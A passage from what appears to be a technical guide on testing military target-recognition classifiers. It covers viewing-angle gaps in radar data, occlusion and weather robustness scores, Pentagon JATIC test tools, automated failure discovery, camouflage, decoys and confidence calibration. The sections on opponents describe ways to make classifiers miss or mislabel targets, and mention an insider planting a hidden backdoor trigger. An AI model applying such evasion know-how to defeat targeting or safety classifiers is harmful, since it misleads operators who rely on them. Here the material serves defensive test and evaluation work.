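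Mean accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at a gap of 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Guessing would give 2.5%. These are the results for networks trained at a single angle:

| Trained at | Tested at 15° | 30° | 45° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | (88%) | 55% | 41% | 22% |
| 30° | 59% | (88%) | 71% | 30% |
| 45° | 47% | 72% | (89%) | 42% |
| 60° | 30% | 39% | 50% | (83%) |

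The figures in brackets come from images taken at the training angle but held back from training. They are probably a little too high, because the training set likely contains near-duplicates of those images.

The table is more informative than the three averages because it shows that a 15-degree gap reduces accuracy much less between 30 and 45 degrees, where accuracy is 71% or 72%, than between 45 and 60, where it is 42% or 50%. Shaya suggests that the radar image changes fastest at steep angles but didn't test this. Shadow length is an unlikely explanation, since the shadow of a vehicle 2.4 metres high shrinks by 4.8 metres between 15 and 30 degrees but by only 1.0 metre between 45 and 60. Layover is a more likely explanation. The top of a vehicle appears shifted towards the radar in the image because its echo returns early. On flat ground this shift is the vehicle's height times the tangent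 of the angle, so for the same vehicle it grows by 0.7 metres between 15 and 30 degrees and by 1.8 metres between 45 and 60.

Training on more angles didn't improve accuracy. At a gap of 15 degrees, mean accuracy was 57.9% with one training angle, 57.5% with two and 56.3% with three. Adding a distant angle could even lower accuracy. A network trained only at 30 degrees scored 71.0% at 45 degrees, but one trained at 15 and 30 degrees scored 63.9%, because half of its training images came from an angle less useful for the test.

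The experiment fixed the total at 230 images per class, so it doesn't show that a developer should collect images from only one angle. Shaya notes that adding angles might help if there were much more data at each. A developer who can collect 230 images at every angle should do so, since networks did far better at angles they had trained on. The experiment also doesn't show what happens at gaps below 15 degrees. It tested one type of network on civilian vehicles, using only the strength of the radar echo, and the training and test images showed vehicles in the same scenes. A buyer who changes the scene as well should expect lower accuracy.

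A tester should ask the supplier for the training angles and test at the angles furthest from them. The standard MSTAR test uses angles 2 degrees from the training angles, so 99% accuracy on it is almost no evidence of accuracy at a difference of 15 degrees.

### When only some classes have images at an angle

A military developer may have images of its own side's vehicles from every angle but of an enemy launcher from only one. Shaya simulated this by giving 30 of the 40 classes training images at two angles and the other 10 at the first angle only. Shaya then tested all 40 classes at the second angle and repeated the experiment until each class had been among the 10.

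| First and second angle | Accuracy if no class has training images at the second angle | Accuracy for the 10 missing classes if the other 30 do | Accuracy for those 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° and 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 85.6% |
| 15° and 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 81.1% |
| 15° and 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 68.6% |

The network classified the missing classes less accurately when its training data included images of the other classes at the test angle. With training at 15 and 60 degrees, it assigned 89.5% of the missing classes' images to one of the 30 well-covered classes. Shaya thinks it learned to assign any image that looked like the second angle to one of the classes it had seen there.

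An average would hide the loss of accuracy on some classes. If all the classes are equally common, adding training images at 45 degrees for 30 of them raises overall accuracy at that angle from 41% to about 68%, while accuracy on the other 10 falls from 41% to 29%. A developer could truthfully report a big improvement even though the program had become worse at recognising the launcher. The tester should therefore report accuracy separately for each important class at each angle.

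Shaya proposes a simple precaution for use in the field. The system has the angle of each image, so it can compare that angle with the training angles for each class the vehicle might belong to, and send the image to an analyst if the gap is large. This requires no change to the network, but the supplier has to disclose the training angles for every class.

### Hiding part of the vehicle

Vehicles in use are often partly hidden by trees, smoke or snow. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tested how well versions of CLIP classify partly hidden military vehicles. CLIP is a type of model that learns from captioned pictures from the internet. It can classify an image by comparing it with a written description of each class, so it needs no labelled examples of the vehicles.

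The researchers collected about 50 photographs of each of 18 military vehicles, including tanks, armoured carriers and artillery, and covered parts of the images with grey in five ways:

- Slide: a grey area spreads from the left edge, as if the vehicle were behind a building.
- Bars: six vertical bars grow wider, like tree trunks.
- Grid: random squares of a 10 by 10 grid turn grey.
- Rain: thin, nearly vertical streaks cover the image.
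- Snow: dots one to three pixels across cover the image.

They increased the covered share from 0% to 100% in steps of 5% and measured accuracy at each of the 21 levels. To compare models, they reduced each curve to a single number, the normalised area under the curve. If A₀ is the accuracy on uncovered images and A₁ to A₂₀ are the accuracies at the following levels, the score is

(1/A₀) × (1/20) × [(A₀ + A₁)/2 + (A₁ + A₂)/2 + … + (A₁₉ + A₂₀)/2]

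The part after 1/A₀ is the average accuracy over the whole range. Dividing by A₀ expresses it as a share of the accuracy on clean images. For example, a model tested at five levels instead of 21 might have accuracies of 80%, 70%, 50%, 20% and 10%. The averages of neighbouring levels are then 75%, 60%, 35% and 15%. Their mean is 46%, and dividing by 80% gives a score of 58%.

PE-Core-ViT-L, which was right on 81.0% of clean images, scored 61.3% for rain and snow and 78.9% for slide, bars and grid. With about 80% of the image covered, bars lowered its accuracy by 21.6 points and rain by 60.2. Large blocks leave some parts of the vehicle untouched, while fine streaks and dots damage every part. The two scores can be compared because they come from a single model, so dividing by A₀ affects both equally. A tester who covered images only with large squares, the easiest method, would have got a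 much too favourable result.

The type of network also mattered. An older kind of network, which first processes small neighbourhoods of an image and then combines them, scored 38.2% for snow. A transformer, which can relate distant parts of an image from the start, scored 60.0%. Both had a clean accuracy of 34.8%, which would be too low to be much use to an army, but because it was the same for both, this comparison is also fair.

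### How a normalised score can mislead

When clean accuracies differ, the score can put models in the wrong order. CLIPA-ViT-L had a clean accuracy of 55.6% and an average score of 65.1% over the five kinds of covering. PE-Core-ViT-B had 70.5% and 56.0%. The first looks more robust by 9 points. Multiplying each score by the clean accuracy undoes the division and gives the average accuracy over all levels:

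- CLIPA-ViT-L: 0.556 × 0.651 = 36.2%
- PE-Core-ViT-B: 0.705 × 0.560 = 39.5%

PE-Core-ViT-B was right slightly more often, but its score is lower because it had more accuracy to lose. In the extreme case, a program that guesses at random scores 100% because its accuracy is the same at every level.

The same problem affects the study's warning about further training. van Woerden and colleagues took CLIPA-ViT-L and trained only a new final layer on 16 photographs per class. Clean accuracy rose from 55.6% to 88.0% according to the abstract, or to 84.0% according to the results table and the main text. The snow score fell from 54.0% to 36.0%, which the researchers describe as a loss of robustness. Using the figures in the results table, the average accuracies look different:

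| Training on the vehicles | Clean accuracy | Snow score | Average accuracy over all snow levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 54.0% | 30.0% |
| Final layer only | 84.0% | 36.0% | 30.2% |
| Whole network | 93.3% | 44.5% | 41.5% |

Training only the final layer left the average accuracy in snow unchanged. Training the whole network raised that average by more than 11 points, although the snow score fell. Van Woerden and colleagues acknowledge that the normalisation accounts for part of the fall.

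Some of the loss may be real. With snow covering 30% of the image, the model with the new final layer was right 43.1% of the time, compared with 49.1% for the original. The test set had only about 540 images and the researchers ran each test once, so 6 points is about the smallest difference that could be distinguished from chance. If the difference is real, the retrained model is better in light snow and worse in heavier snow, and a buyer would need to know how much snow to expect.

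A single score that averages accuracy equally over all levels of coverage gives an image that is 95% covered the same weight as one that is 5% covered, yet few buyers expect a program to identify a tank when only 5% of the image is visible. This is a reason to avoid single scores and publish the curve of accuracy against coverage instead. If someone insists on one number, it is better to average the accuracies over the levels of coverage the mission is likely to involve.

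### What simulated weather can stand in for

The TNO study simulated snow with grey dots. Real snow also lowers contrast, settles on vehicles and changes the ground, so a tester needs to know how well simulated weather predicts the effects of real weather.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared the two for a large number of models that label every pixel in driving scenes. They trained the models on clear images, then tested them on digitally altered images and on real photographs taken in bad conditions. The correlations show how well a model's result on one predicts its result on the other, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation:

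| Simulated condition | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 alterations | All bad conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Going by the squared correlations, the simulated results account for 75% of the variation in real results for snow, but only 12% for fog and 7% for night. Simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did. Simulated snow did surprisingly well even though it looked quite different from real snow to a human viewer, so a tester can't judge a simulation by how realistic it looks.

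Agnihotri and colleagues' results for fog and night are a good argument for photographing real bad weather, although they conclude that researchers don't need to. Even a high correlation between simulated and real accuracy supports only a comparison between models. Suppose three classifiers score 90%, 80% and 70% in simulated snow and 60%, 50% and 40% in real snow. The correlation is perfect, and the simulation correctly shows which classifier is best, but it overstates the accuracy of each by 30 percentage points.

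*A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) also suggests that simulated fog differs from real fog in ways that affect detection. Detectors trained only on simulated fog did slightly worse in real fog than a detector trained on clear images. The study used simulated fog for training, so it is only indirect evidence about using it for testing, but realistic simulated fog should have helped the detectors in real fog.

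Simulation has a clear advantage over real photographs because it can change the weather and nothing else. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) tested programs that detect drones in the sky on identical computer-generated scenes in clear and bad weather. With real photographs, the foggy scenes would also have contained different drones at different distances. Snow raised the share of missed drones by 15.8 percentage points and fog by 12.7, while the share of false reports hardly changed. This suggests that a test in bad weather needs many targets, because a test that mostly counts false reports could miss the whole effect.

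Testers can improve a simulation by matching it to real images. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for programs that count people in crowds, measures a few properties of photographs taken in real rain and snow, and requires the simulated weather to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of those measurements. This rules out unrealistically heavy or light weather. The benchmark's documentation makes clear that this doesn't show that a program which does well in the simulation will do well in real rain.

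Radar works in most weather, so radar tests mainly need simulated vehicles and angles. The choice of simulator matters here too. In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) combined two simulators that simplify the physics differently. Networks trained on the combined images reached almost 88% accuracy on the measured MSTAR images, compared with about 99% for networks trained on measured images.

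The most sensible way to use simulated weather is to run the full sweep in simulation, find the conditions where accuracy drops, and spend the budget for real images there. The tester should also collect some real images in conditions where the simulation shows no problem, especially fog and night. Suppose accuracy is 95% in clear weather, 90% in simulated fog and 70% on 200 real foggy images. The simulated fog is then too easy for this classifier, and the tester should base the decision on the 70%.

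### The Pentagon's JATIC tools

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) runs a programme that supplies software for such tests, the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, or JATIC. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, a set of slides about the programme, names a lack of tools for realistic operating conditions as one of the main problems it should solve. The programme covers only the testing of models, not of whole weapons or their operators, and it began with image classification and object detection. Its main tools measure different things:

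| Tool | What it measures | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| DataEval | Whether the data contain duplicates, outliers or possible shortcuts, cover the stated conditions, and differ from the training data | Images, labels and records of the conditions |
| NRTK | How performance changes under simulated haze, blur, vibration and sensor faults | Queries |
| XAITK | Which parts of an image influenced the output (saliency maps) | Queries for some methods, weights for others |
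| HEART | How well the model resists deliberate attacks | Queries for some methods, weights for others |
| RealLabel | Which labels may be wrong, judging by the model's answers | Labels and the model's outputs |

Another component, MAITE, defines a common format for models, datasets and measures, so a tester can connect a classifier once and use it with several tools.

The tools complement each other. DataEval can show that a test set contains too few images in rain, but according to its documentation, it doesn't address robustness to natural changes or to attacks. OpenTeams' *Using JATIC tools* adds that DataEval can estimate a dataset's irreducible error, the error that no classifier could avoid on those images. This estimate is useful before setting an error limit, because no classifier can meet a 1% limit if 3% of the images are too blurred to identify.

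The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) runs the condition sweeps. The company Kitware developed it for testers who can see neither the model nor its training data, according to Kitware's *NAML 2026* (2026). RichardWebster and Veenhuis, in *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*, demonstrate it on a street scene photographed from a drone. They add haze in 30 steps and run an object detector at each step. The detector's score falls almost in a straight line and reaches zero near a haze factor of 2.5, and the detector stops finding small objects well before medium-sized ones. Their sample report advises against operating above a factor of 1.5 without countermeasures. They also simulate as many as 275 water drops on the lens. The score changes more erratically in this test because it depends on where the drops land, so they recommend repeating the test with different random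 positions.

The demonstration uses a single image, and RichardWebster and Veenhuis say a real test needs a more representative set. Another weakness, which a tester could easily copy, is that it treats the detector's own results on the clear image (15 cars, 5 people, 2 trucks and a motorcycle) as the correct answers. A car that the detector missed in clear weather therefore never counts as a miss, and a shadow that it always mistakes for a car counts as correct. The curve measures how much the haze changes the detector's answers. To measure accuracy, the tester has to use true labels.

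A pilot also needs a haze factor of 1.5 converted into visibility in metres before it is useful. For some other effects, such as vibration, focus and air turbulence, NRTK has models based more closely on physics, which take the properties of the lens and sensor as inputs. These can help answer design questions, such as how much a camera can shake before it needs a stabiliser. The default settings assume ordinary colour cameras, so radar and infrared sensors need their own parameters, and NRTK doesn't model all of their physics.

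NRTK's *Validation and Trust*, last updated in February 2026, calls the simulated changes "indicative rather than authoritative". It recommends them for early screening and for comparing models, but not for precise predictions or as the only evidence. At that date, the comparison with real degraded images was still in progress. It also warns that applying effects one after another may not reproduce their combined effect, since adding blur and then noise differs from what a real sensor records in haze. A tester who runs a pairwise design in simulation should therefore trust the results for combined conditions less than those for single ones, and check at least the worst combinations with real images.

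## Searching for failures the test plan did not foresee

A condition sweep tests only the settings the tester chose in advance. Suppose a classifier for camera images finds between 93% and 95% of launchers at depression angles of 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. The tester would expect about 94% at 37 degrees too. But from 36 to 39 degrees, a range the sweep skipped, the launch tube might line up with the cab roof, so that the classifier mistakes most launchers for trucks and finds only 40% of them.

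### Why a grid makes a classifier look predictable

Standard experimental designs estimate performance between the tested points by interpolation, drawing a smooth curve through the measured results. They assume that performance changes continuously and that the scatter of the results shows how far off the curve could be elsewhere. In the example, the four results differ by at most two percentage points, so the design would estimate 94% at 37 degrees with a narrow margin of error. The true figure there is 40%. The Department of Defense guidebook concludes that such designs tend to overestimate how predictable learned models are and fail to find their worst behaviour. With aircraft, testers add points where they expect trouble, but this doesn't solve the problem for learned models because testers rarely know where they will fail.

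The guidebook doesn't measure how often learned models fail in this way. The network that read rotated digits lost accuracy gradually, but an average over many images can fall smoothly while the labels of individual images flip back and forth. The guidebook calls a model brittle if very small changes in the input cause sharply different outputs. Testers may be unable to reproduce their results with such a model, because a second flight past the same launcher never produces exactly the same image.

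Testing at random angles removes the fixed gaps of the grid, but the number of tests needed rises quickly with the number of factors. The band covers 3 of the 45 degrees, or 1/15 of the range, so 44 random angles have a 95% chance of including at least one inside it. If the failure also occurs for only 1/15 of the directions the vehicle can face, the tester needs 673 random combinations for the same chance. A third factor of this kind raises the number to about 10,100. Even then, the tester could not distinguish a single wrong label inside the band from any other error.

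### Average and worst-case performance

If launchers appear equally often at every angle from 15 to 60 degrees, the program in the example finds 90.4% of them overall (94% × 14/15 + 40% × 1/15). It would meet a 90% minimum, but a drone that always looked down at 37 degrees would still miss most launchers. The guidebook calls for separate figures for average and worst-case performance, which may therefore need different methods. A standard test design may be good enough for the average. For the worst case, the guidebook recommends sequential red-teaming, in which testers act as an opponent and use each result to plan the next attempt. Mathematical methods can sometimes put a limit on a model's worst error, but they need access to its weights.

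A useful measure of worst-case performance is the lowest accuracy in any group of images that matters to the mission and is large enough to measure. The worst single image is less useful, since every imperfect classifier gets some image wrong. Chance will lower the worst group's score. If a classifier is 90% accurate everywhere and the tester divides 2,000 images into 50 groups of 40, the worst group will score about 78% on average. The tester should test the worst groups again on new images before calling them weaknesses.

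### Grouping errors by what the images share

To find a weakness that nobody foresaw, a tester can look for features that many of the wrongly labelled images share. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026), a study of medical images, defines an error slice as a group of images that share a recognisable attribute and on which the classifier does consistently worse. The tester also has to check how common the feature is among the images the classifier got right. Suppose 30 of the 50 wrongly labelled images show snow. If 100 of the 1,000 test images show snow, the error rate is 30% in snow and about 2% elsewhere, which is alarming. If 600 of them show snow, the error rate is 5% with or without it, so there is no sign that snow is a problem.

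If the tester has recorded the weather for every image, this takes only a simple count. It is harder when the shared attribute isn't in the records. Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, tested an automatic method for such cases at TNO, the Dutch organisation behind the study of partly hidden vehicles. It has five steps:

1. Run the classifier on labelled test images and record which ones it gets right.
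2. Use a CLIP model to turn each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for images with similar content.
3. Subtract from each embedding the average embedding of its class, so that what remains mostly describes the surroundings.
4. Compress the remainders to ten numbers each and run a clustering program, which finds groups of images with similar remainders.
5. Show ten images from each group to a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, and ask it for five words on what they share.

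The tester can then calculate the classifier's accuracy for each group. An invented example with only two numbers per embedding shows what the subtraction does:

| Image | Embedding | Class average | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank in snow | (9, 4) | (9, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Tank on grass | (9, 0) | (9, 2) | (0, −2) |
| Truck in snow | (1, 4) | (1, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Truck on grass | (1, 0) | (1, 2) | (0, −2) |

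Before the subtraction, the tank in snow is closest to the other tank. Afterwards it matches the truck in snow, so the clustering program will group the images by their surroundings.

### What the TNO method found

Alblas and colleagues first tried the method on dogs, which are common in the pictures CLIP learned from. They trained a classifier on 93 breeds, and it labelled 90% of 887 test images correctly. The method found nine groups, including puppies, dogs lying on furniture and dogs at shows. When the researchers checked the leading words of eight descriptions by hand, the words fitted between 79% and 100% of the images. The classifier was right on 96% of dogs on grass and 94% of dogs in snow, but on only 71% of a group with cluttered backgrounds, blur and low resolution.

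The 71% is weak evidence because the group contains only 14 images, four of which the classifier got wrong. A classifier that is 90% accurate everywhere would make at least four errors on 14 images about 4% of the time. With nine groups, the chance that at least one looks this bad could be as high as a third. The method also left 53% of the images outside every group, so it may have missed other weaknesses.

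The researchers then altered every dog picture by adding simulated rain, snow, motion blur or vertical bars, or by blacking out one side. Accuracy fell to 38%. The method sorted the pictures into three groups, one with rain and snow, one with almost all of the bars, and one with blur and blacked-out sides. The descriptions mostly fitted, although one wrongly included "indoor". Lightly and heavily altered pictures ended up in the same groups, so the groups don't show how much snow makes the classifier fail. Because the researchers altered every picture, we also don't know whether the method would find 30 snowy images among 800 clean ones, which is closer to what a tester needs.

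The method revealed little new when it was tried on military vehicles. The researchers cut 289 vehicle images from three public videos from Ukraine and had a CLIP model classify them without further training. The model was right on 81% of the images from the first video, 45% from the second and 88% from the third. The method's groups largely matched the videos. One group of 57 images, with an accuracy of 44%, came almost entirely from the second video, so the method did find the weak spot, but the tester could have found it by calculating the accuracy for each video. The group's description was "silhouette, color, angle, background, lighting", which leaves out the obvious problem, the low quality of the footage.

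Adding two more collections of military images gave 2,197 images and 22 groups. Most groups contained images from only one collection, and terms such as "low resolution" and "small" recurred in the descriptions.

Alblas and colleagues suggest two explanations. CLIP probably saw fewer military vehicles than dogs in training, and the vehicles' surroundings vary less. In the example with two numbers, if every tank picture showed snow, the class average would be (9, 4), and subtracting it would remove the snow along with the tank. The experiments can't show how much each explanation contributes.

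The set-up may also have affected the results. The same CLIP model classified the vehicles and made the embeddings, so a detail it can't represent could cause errors and also prevent those errors from being grouped together. The vision-language model was asked what the images had in common, with lighting, backgrounds and angle given as examples, which may be why these words appeared so often in its answers. Asking how a group differs from the other images might work better.

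The researchers conclude that such methods can't yet fully automate this kind of testing but could help analysts decide where to look. That seems right, because people had to work out what the military groups meant.

*HiBug2* (2025) first uses a model to tag each image with attributes, then searches for combinations of tags with high error rates. It starts with tags partly because embeddings such as CLIP's mix many attributes together, which makes it hard to group images by the attribute that matters. Military testers often have some tags already, such as the sensor, site and time of day. But searching through many tags produces false leads. Six attributes with four values each give 240 pairs of values from different attributes. If the check on each pair has a 5% chance of flagging a harmless one, about 12 pairs will be flagged even if the classifier has no weakness.

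### Letting each result choose the next input

Grouping only finds weaknesses that the test images already contain. To find others, a tester can use sequential search, in which each result helps to choose the next input. This works best with a measure of how close the classifier came to an error. If the product shows its confidence for every class, the tester can use the margin, which is the confidence in the correct class minus the highest confidence in any other. A negative margin means a wrong label. Here is an invented search with simulated pictures of a launcher, in which haze runs from 0 to 1:

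| Query | Depression angle | Haze | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20° | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 50° | 0.2 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 20° | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 50° | 0.8 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 55° | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 45° | 0.8 | 0.15 |
| 7 | 40° | 0.8 | −0.10 |

The first four queries form a small grid, and the classifier gets them all right. The tester then tries angles on either side of the one with the lowest margin and finds an error at 40 degrees. If the product shows only labels, all correct answers look the same, so the tester has to send several images at each setting and use the share of errors to guide the search instead.

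*SimFusion* (2026), a method for testing self-driving software, automates such a loop. It runs a first set of simulated scenarios and scores how critical each one is. It then picks high-scoring scenarios, combines their settings (such as the car's speed and the distance to a pedestrian), changes some of them slightly and runs the new versions. When the testing budget runs out, it returns every scenario in which the software failed.

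Another approach, Bayesian optimisation, fits a statistical model to the results so far and picks the next input where this model predicts a failure or is very uncertain. *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (2026) points out that images have too many dimensions for this to work well directly, and that the uneven behaviour of neural networks can mislead the search. Sequential search therefore depends partly on smoothness, as a grid does. In the table, the margin shrank gradually as the inputs approached the error. If it had stayed at 0.80 right up to the edge of the failure, the tester would have had no indication of where to search next. Starting from several places and making some queries at random reduces the risk of missing such a failure.

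Search also requires a way to produce any input on demand, usually a simulator. According to the guidebook, the existing tools for automated search all assume that the simulator is accredited, meaning that an authority has approved it for this use. Even then, a failure found by the search may come from a flaw in the simulator rather than the classifier, so important failures need to be checked against real images, as simulated weather does.

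*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes two grounds on which testers call a system safe: a limited search found no failure, or the estimated probability of failure is below a set threshold. The first is much weaker evidence, because a bad search also finds no failures. Even a search that finds many failures may have found the same weakness repeatedly, and according to *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), successful searches usually cover only a limited part of the possible failures.

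### Why a search can't give the error rate in use

Suppose 5% of the images the classifier sees in use are difficult, and it gets 40% of those wrong but only 1% of the rest. Its error rate in use is 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 1% = 2.95%. A search with 300 queries might use 200 difficult images and 100 ordinary ones, and find 80 errors among the difficult images and one among the ordinary ones. The error rate in the search would be 81 out of 300, or 27%, about nine times the rate in use. A more efficient search would find a higher rate in the same classifier.

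Statisticians can correct for this by weighting each result. The weight is the chance that such an image appears in use, divided by the chance that the search picks it. Difficult images make up 5% of use and two thirds of the queries, so their weight is 0.05 / 0.667 = 0.075. Ordinary images have a weight of 0.95 / 0.333 = 2.85. The corrected rate is

(80 × 0.075 + 1 × 2.85) / 300 = 2.95%

*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) found in 1,000 trials that the unweighted error rate on deliberately chosen images was biased, and that this kind of weighting brought the bias close to zero.

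A single corrected estimate can still be far off. Here, the one error among the ordinary images accounts for about a third of the estimate. With two such errors the estimate would be 3.9%, and with none it would be 2.0%. The tester also has to know how common difficult images are in use and how likely the search was to pick each image. A tester who follows hunches doesn't know that likelihood.

It is usually simpler to measure the error rate on a random independent test set and give the search a separate budget. The tester can then list the failures found, with the conditions under which each occurred and the number of queries needed to find it. An opponent is more likely to find a failure that takes seven queries than one that takes 70,000.

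### Testing against an opponent

The error rate is 2.95% only if 5% of images are difficult. If an opponent learns what makes an image difficult and raises that share to 60%, the error rate becomes 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 1% = 24.4%. Testers therefore need separate results for inputs that an opponent has deliberately changed.

For camouflage, the best test compares the same vehicles in the same places with and without their covering. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, came fairly close to this at TNO. They trained a program to find and identify 15 types of military vehicle, using only pictures without camouflage, and tested it on 303 real pictures of camouflaged vehicles. They then trained it again with a mixture that included pictures to which an image-editing model had added camouflage. The scores run from 0 to 100 and combine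 correct labels with accurate location, so they aren't percentages of correct answers:

| Test pictures | Trained without camouflage | Trained with added camouflage |
|---|---|---|
| No camouflage | 86.6 | 87.7 |
| All camouflage | 56.8 | 69.9 |
| Foliage | 54.1 | 74.2 |
| Netting | 60.4 | 74.8 |
| Multispectral | 75.4 | 70.9 |

Camouflage lowered the original program's score by almost 30 points, although the vehicles were mostly close to the camera and clearly visible. The main difficulty was telling similar types apart. The extra training recovered 13 points, but the score for multispectral camouflage, which works against several kinds of sensor, fell. That fall is within the variation between training runs, so it may be chance, but it still shows why a buyer should ask for a separate result for each type of camouflage. The study tested one program, and the pictures with and without camouflage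 came from different scenes, which may explain part of the gap between their scores.

A decoy is a non-target built to look like a target, so it belongs among the non-targets in the test, with its own limit on false alarms. Decoys lower precision just as the combine harvesters did, except that an opponent can choose how many to add. The test should include decoys that the developer has never seen, because a program can learn to recognise familiar ones.

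Good evidence shows that decoys work in war, but there is less evidence about their effect on classifiers. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) cites media reports that half the drones in Russian swarms launched at Ukraine were decoys, which look similar to armed drones on radar. Maurin, who founded a company that makes decoys, also argues for using them against automated classifiers, but calls the effect "my proposal, not an observed result".

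A tester who alters a target's markings should distinguish between hiding the target and making it look harmless. Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, digitally added patterns to the hulls of uncrewed attack boats in pictures from shore cameras. The patterns hid the boat from the camera's program in up to 29% of attempts, and less often when the simulated attacker knew less about the program. None of the 420 patterns and settings tested made the program label an attack boat as harmless. The distinction matters because radar still detects a hidden boat and the system can raise an alarm when the camera misses it, whereas a boat labeled harmless sets off no such alarm.

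If the 420 attempts had been independent random cases, they would support a classifier failure rate below about 0.7%. But an opponent doesn't choose at random and needs only one disguise that works. Reifschneider expects that physically disguising the craft, for example as a fishing boat, could get it labeled harmless, but assumed this rather than measuring it.

Reifschneider then tested a defence that compares the camera's label with the boat's movement. The test used recorded ship tracks with simulated attacks added. When boats labelled "recreational" headed straight for the target at 15 to 20 knots, a check on how fast they were closing in flagged 94% to 95% of them. Combined with a check on speed, it also wrongly flagged 12.3% of genuine recreational traffic.

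People can't judge by eye whether a disguise will fool a classifier. Bruce Draper, who managed a DARPA programme on deceiving AI, told FlightGlobal around 2020 that "what spoofs them is different from what spoofs us". A classifier may still recognise a tank under a net that hides it from soldiers, and a small marking they would ignore may change how the classifier labels it.

The opponent may also be someone who helped build the classifier. In theory, such a person could plant a hidden trigger that causes wrong labels and that no feasible set of queries would reveal. This holds if there are digital signatures that nobody can feasibly forge, as most cryptographers assume.

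## Checking whether the confidence score warns of errors

A classifier will make some errors in use, however thorough the testing. These errors do less harm if its confidence score drops when it is likely to be wrong, because an analyst can then check those images. In the Air Force's missile test, confidence stayed at about 90% while accuracy fell to about 25%. A tester can check for this problem beforehand if the product shows its confidence scores.

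### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, the tester sorts the test images into bins by confidence and compares each bin's mean confidence with the share of the classifier's labels that are correct. Here are invented results for 1,000 images, 900 from oblique angles and 100 from steep ones. For simplicity, each bin's mean confidence is the same for both kinds of view.

| Confidence | Mean | Right, all views | Gap | Right, steep views | Gap |
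|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 or more | 95% | 564 of 600 (94%) | 1 point | 25 of 50 (50%) | 45 points |
| 0.70 to 0.90 | 80% | 237 of 300 (79%) | 1 point | 16 of 40 (40%) | 40 points |
| Below 0.70 | 60% | 61 of 100 (61%) | 1 point | 3 of 10 (30%) | 30 points |

The most common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It is the average of the gaps, weighted by the number of images in each bin:

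ECE = Σ (images in bin / all images) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

For all views, the ECE is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1 point, which is excellent. For steep views alone, it is 0.5 × 45 + 0.4 × 40 + 0.1 × 30 = 41.5 points. The program's mean confidence on steep views is 85.5%, but only 44% of its labels are right.

The overall expected calibration error (ECE) is low partly because steep views are rare and partly because the program is slightly underconfident on oblique ones. In the top confidence bin, it labels 98% of oblique images correctly with a mean confidence of 95%, which offsets its overconfidence on steep images. The tester should therefore calculate the ECE separately for every condition that matters to the mission.

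*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) suggests also reporting the largest gap in any bin when errors have serious consequences, since an average can hide a large gap. This wouldn't help in the example, because no bin has a gap of more than 1 point until the tester separates the views. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that errors can also cancel out inside a bin. If a bin holds 50 images with a confidence of 75%, of which 90% are labelled correctly, and 50 with a confidence of 85%, of which 70% are labelled correctly, its gap is zero, even though both halves are off by 15 points and the more confident labels are less accurate.

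Small bins can make calibration look worse than it is, because chance creates gaps between confidence and measured accuracy even when the program is perfectly calibrated. If its true accuracy in a bin is 90% and the bin has 25 images, the measured accuracy will differ from 90% by about 5 points on average. An ECE of 5 points from bins of that size is therefore not evidence of bad calibration. The 41.5 points for steep views are far too large to be due to chance, even with only 100 images.

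### Correcting the scores

A supplier whose classifier is overconfident may offer to correct the scores without retraining it. The usual method, temperature scaling, divides the raw scores by a constant before the program converts them into shares. The launcher image described earlier had raw scores of 4.0, 1.4 and 0.6, which gave a confidence of 90%. Dividing them by 2 gives 2.0, 0.7 and 0.3, which lowers the confidence to 69% without changing the label. The supplier chooses the constant that makes the scores best fit a set of labelled images.

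A single constant can't correct the program's confidence in the example, which should be higher for oblique views and much lower for steep ones. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) found a similar conflict in real data. They trained 420 networks on eight tasks with photographs and medical images, then tested them under real changes such as a different hospital scanner. Methods that improved calibration under the new conditions often worsened it under the old ones. Networks built on large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated than networks trained from scratch. These results give a buyer reason to ask how the supplier built the classifier, but none of the tasks used radar, so the buyer still needs to measure the classifier's calibration.

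### Passing doubtful cases to an analyst

Using a confidence threshold to pass images to an analyst, known as abstention, works only if wrong labels tend to have lower confidence than right ones. To check, the tester ranks the test images from most to least confident and calculates the error rate among the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) plots this error rate against the share of images answered, which gives a risk-coverage curve. The three bins in the example give three points on the curve:

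| Share answered | Error rate | With a useless score | With a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6.0% | 13.8% | 0% |
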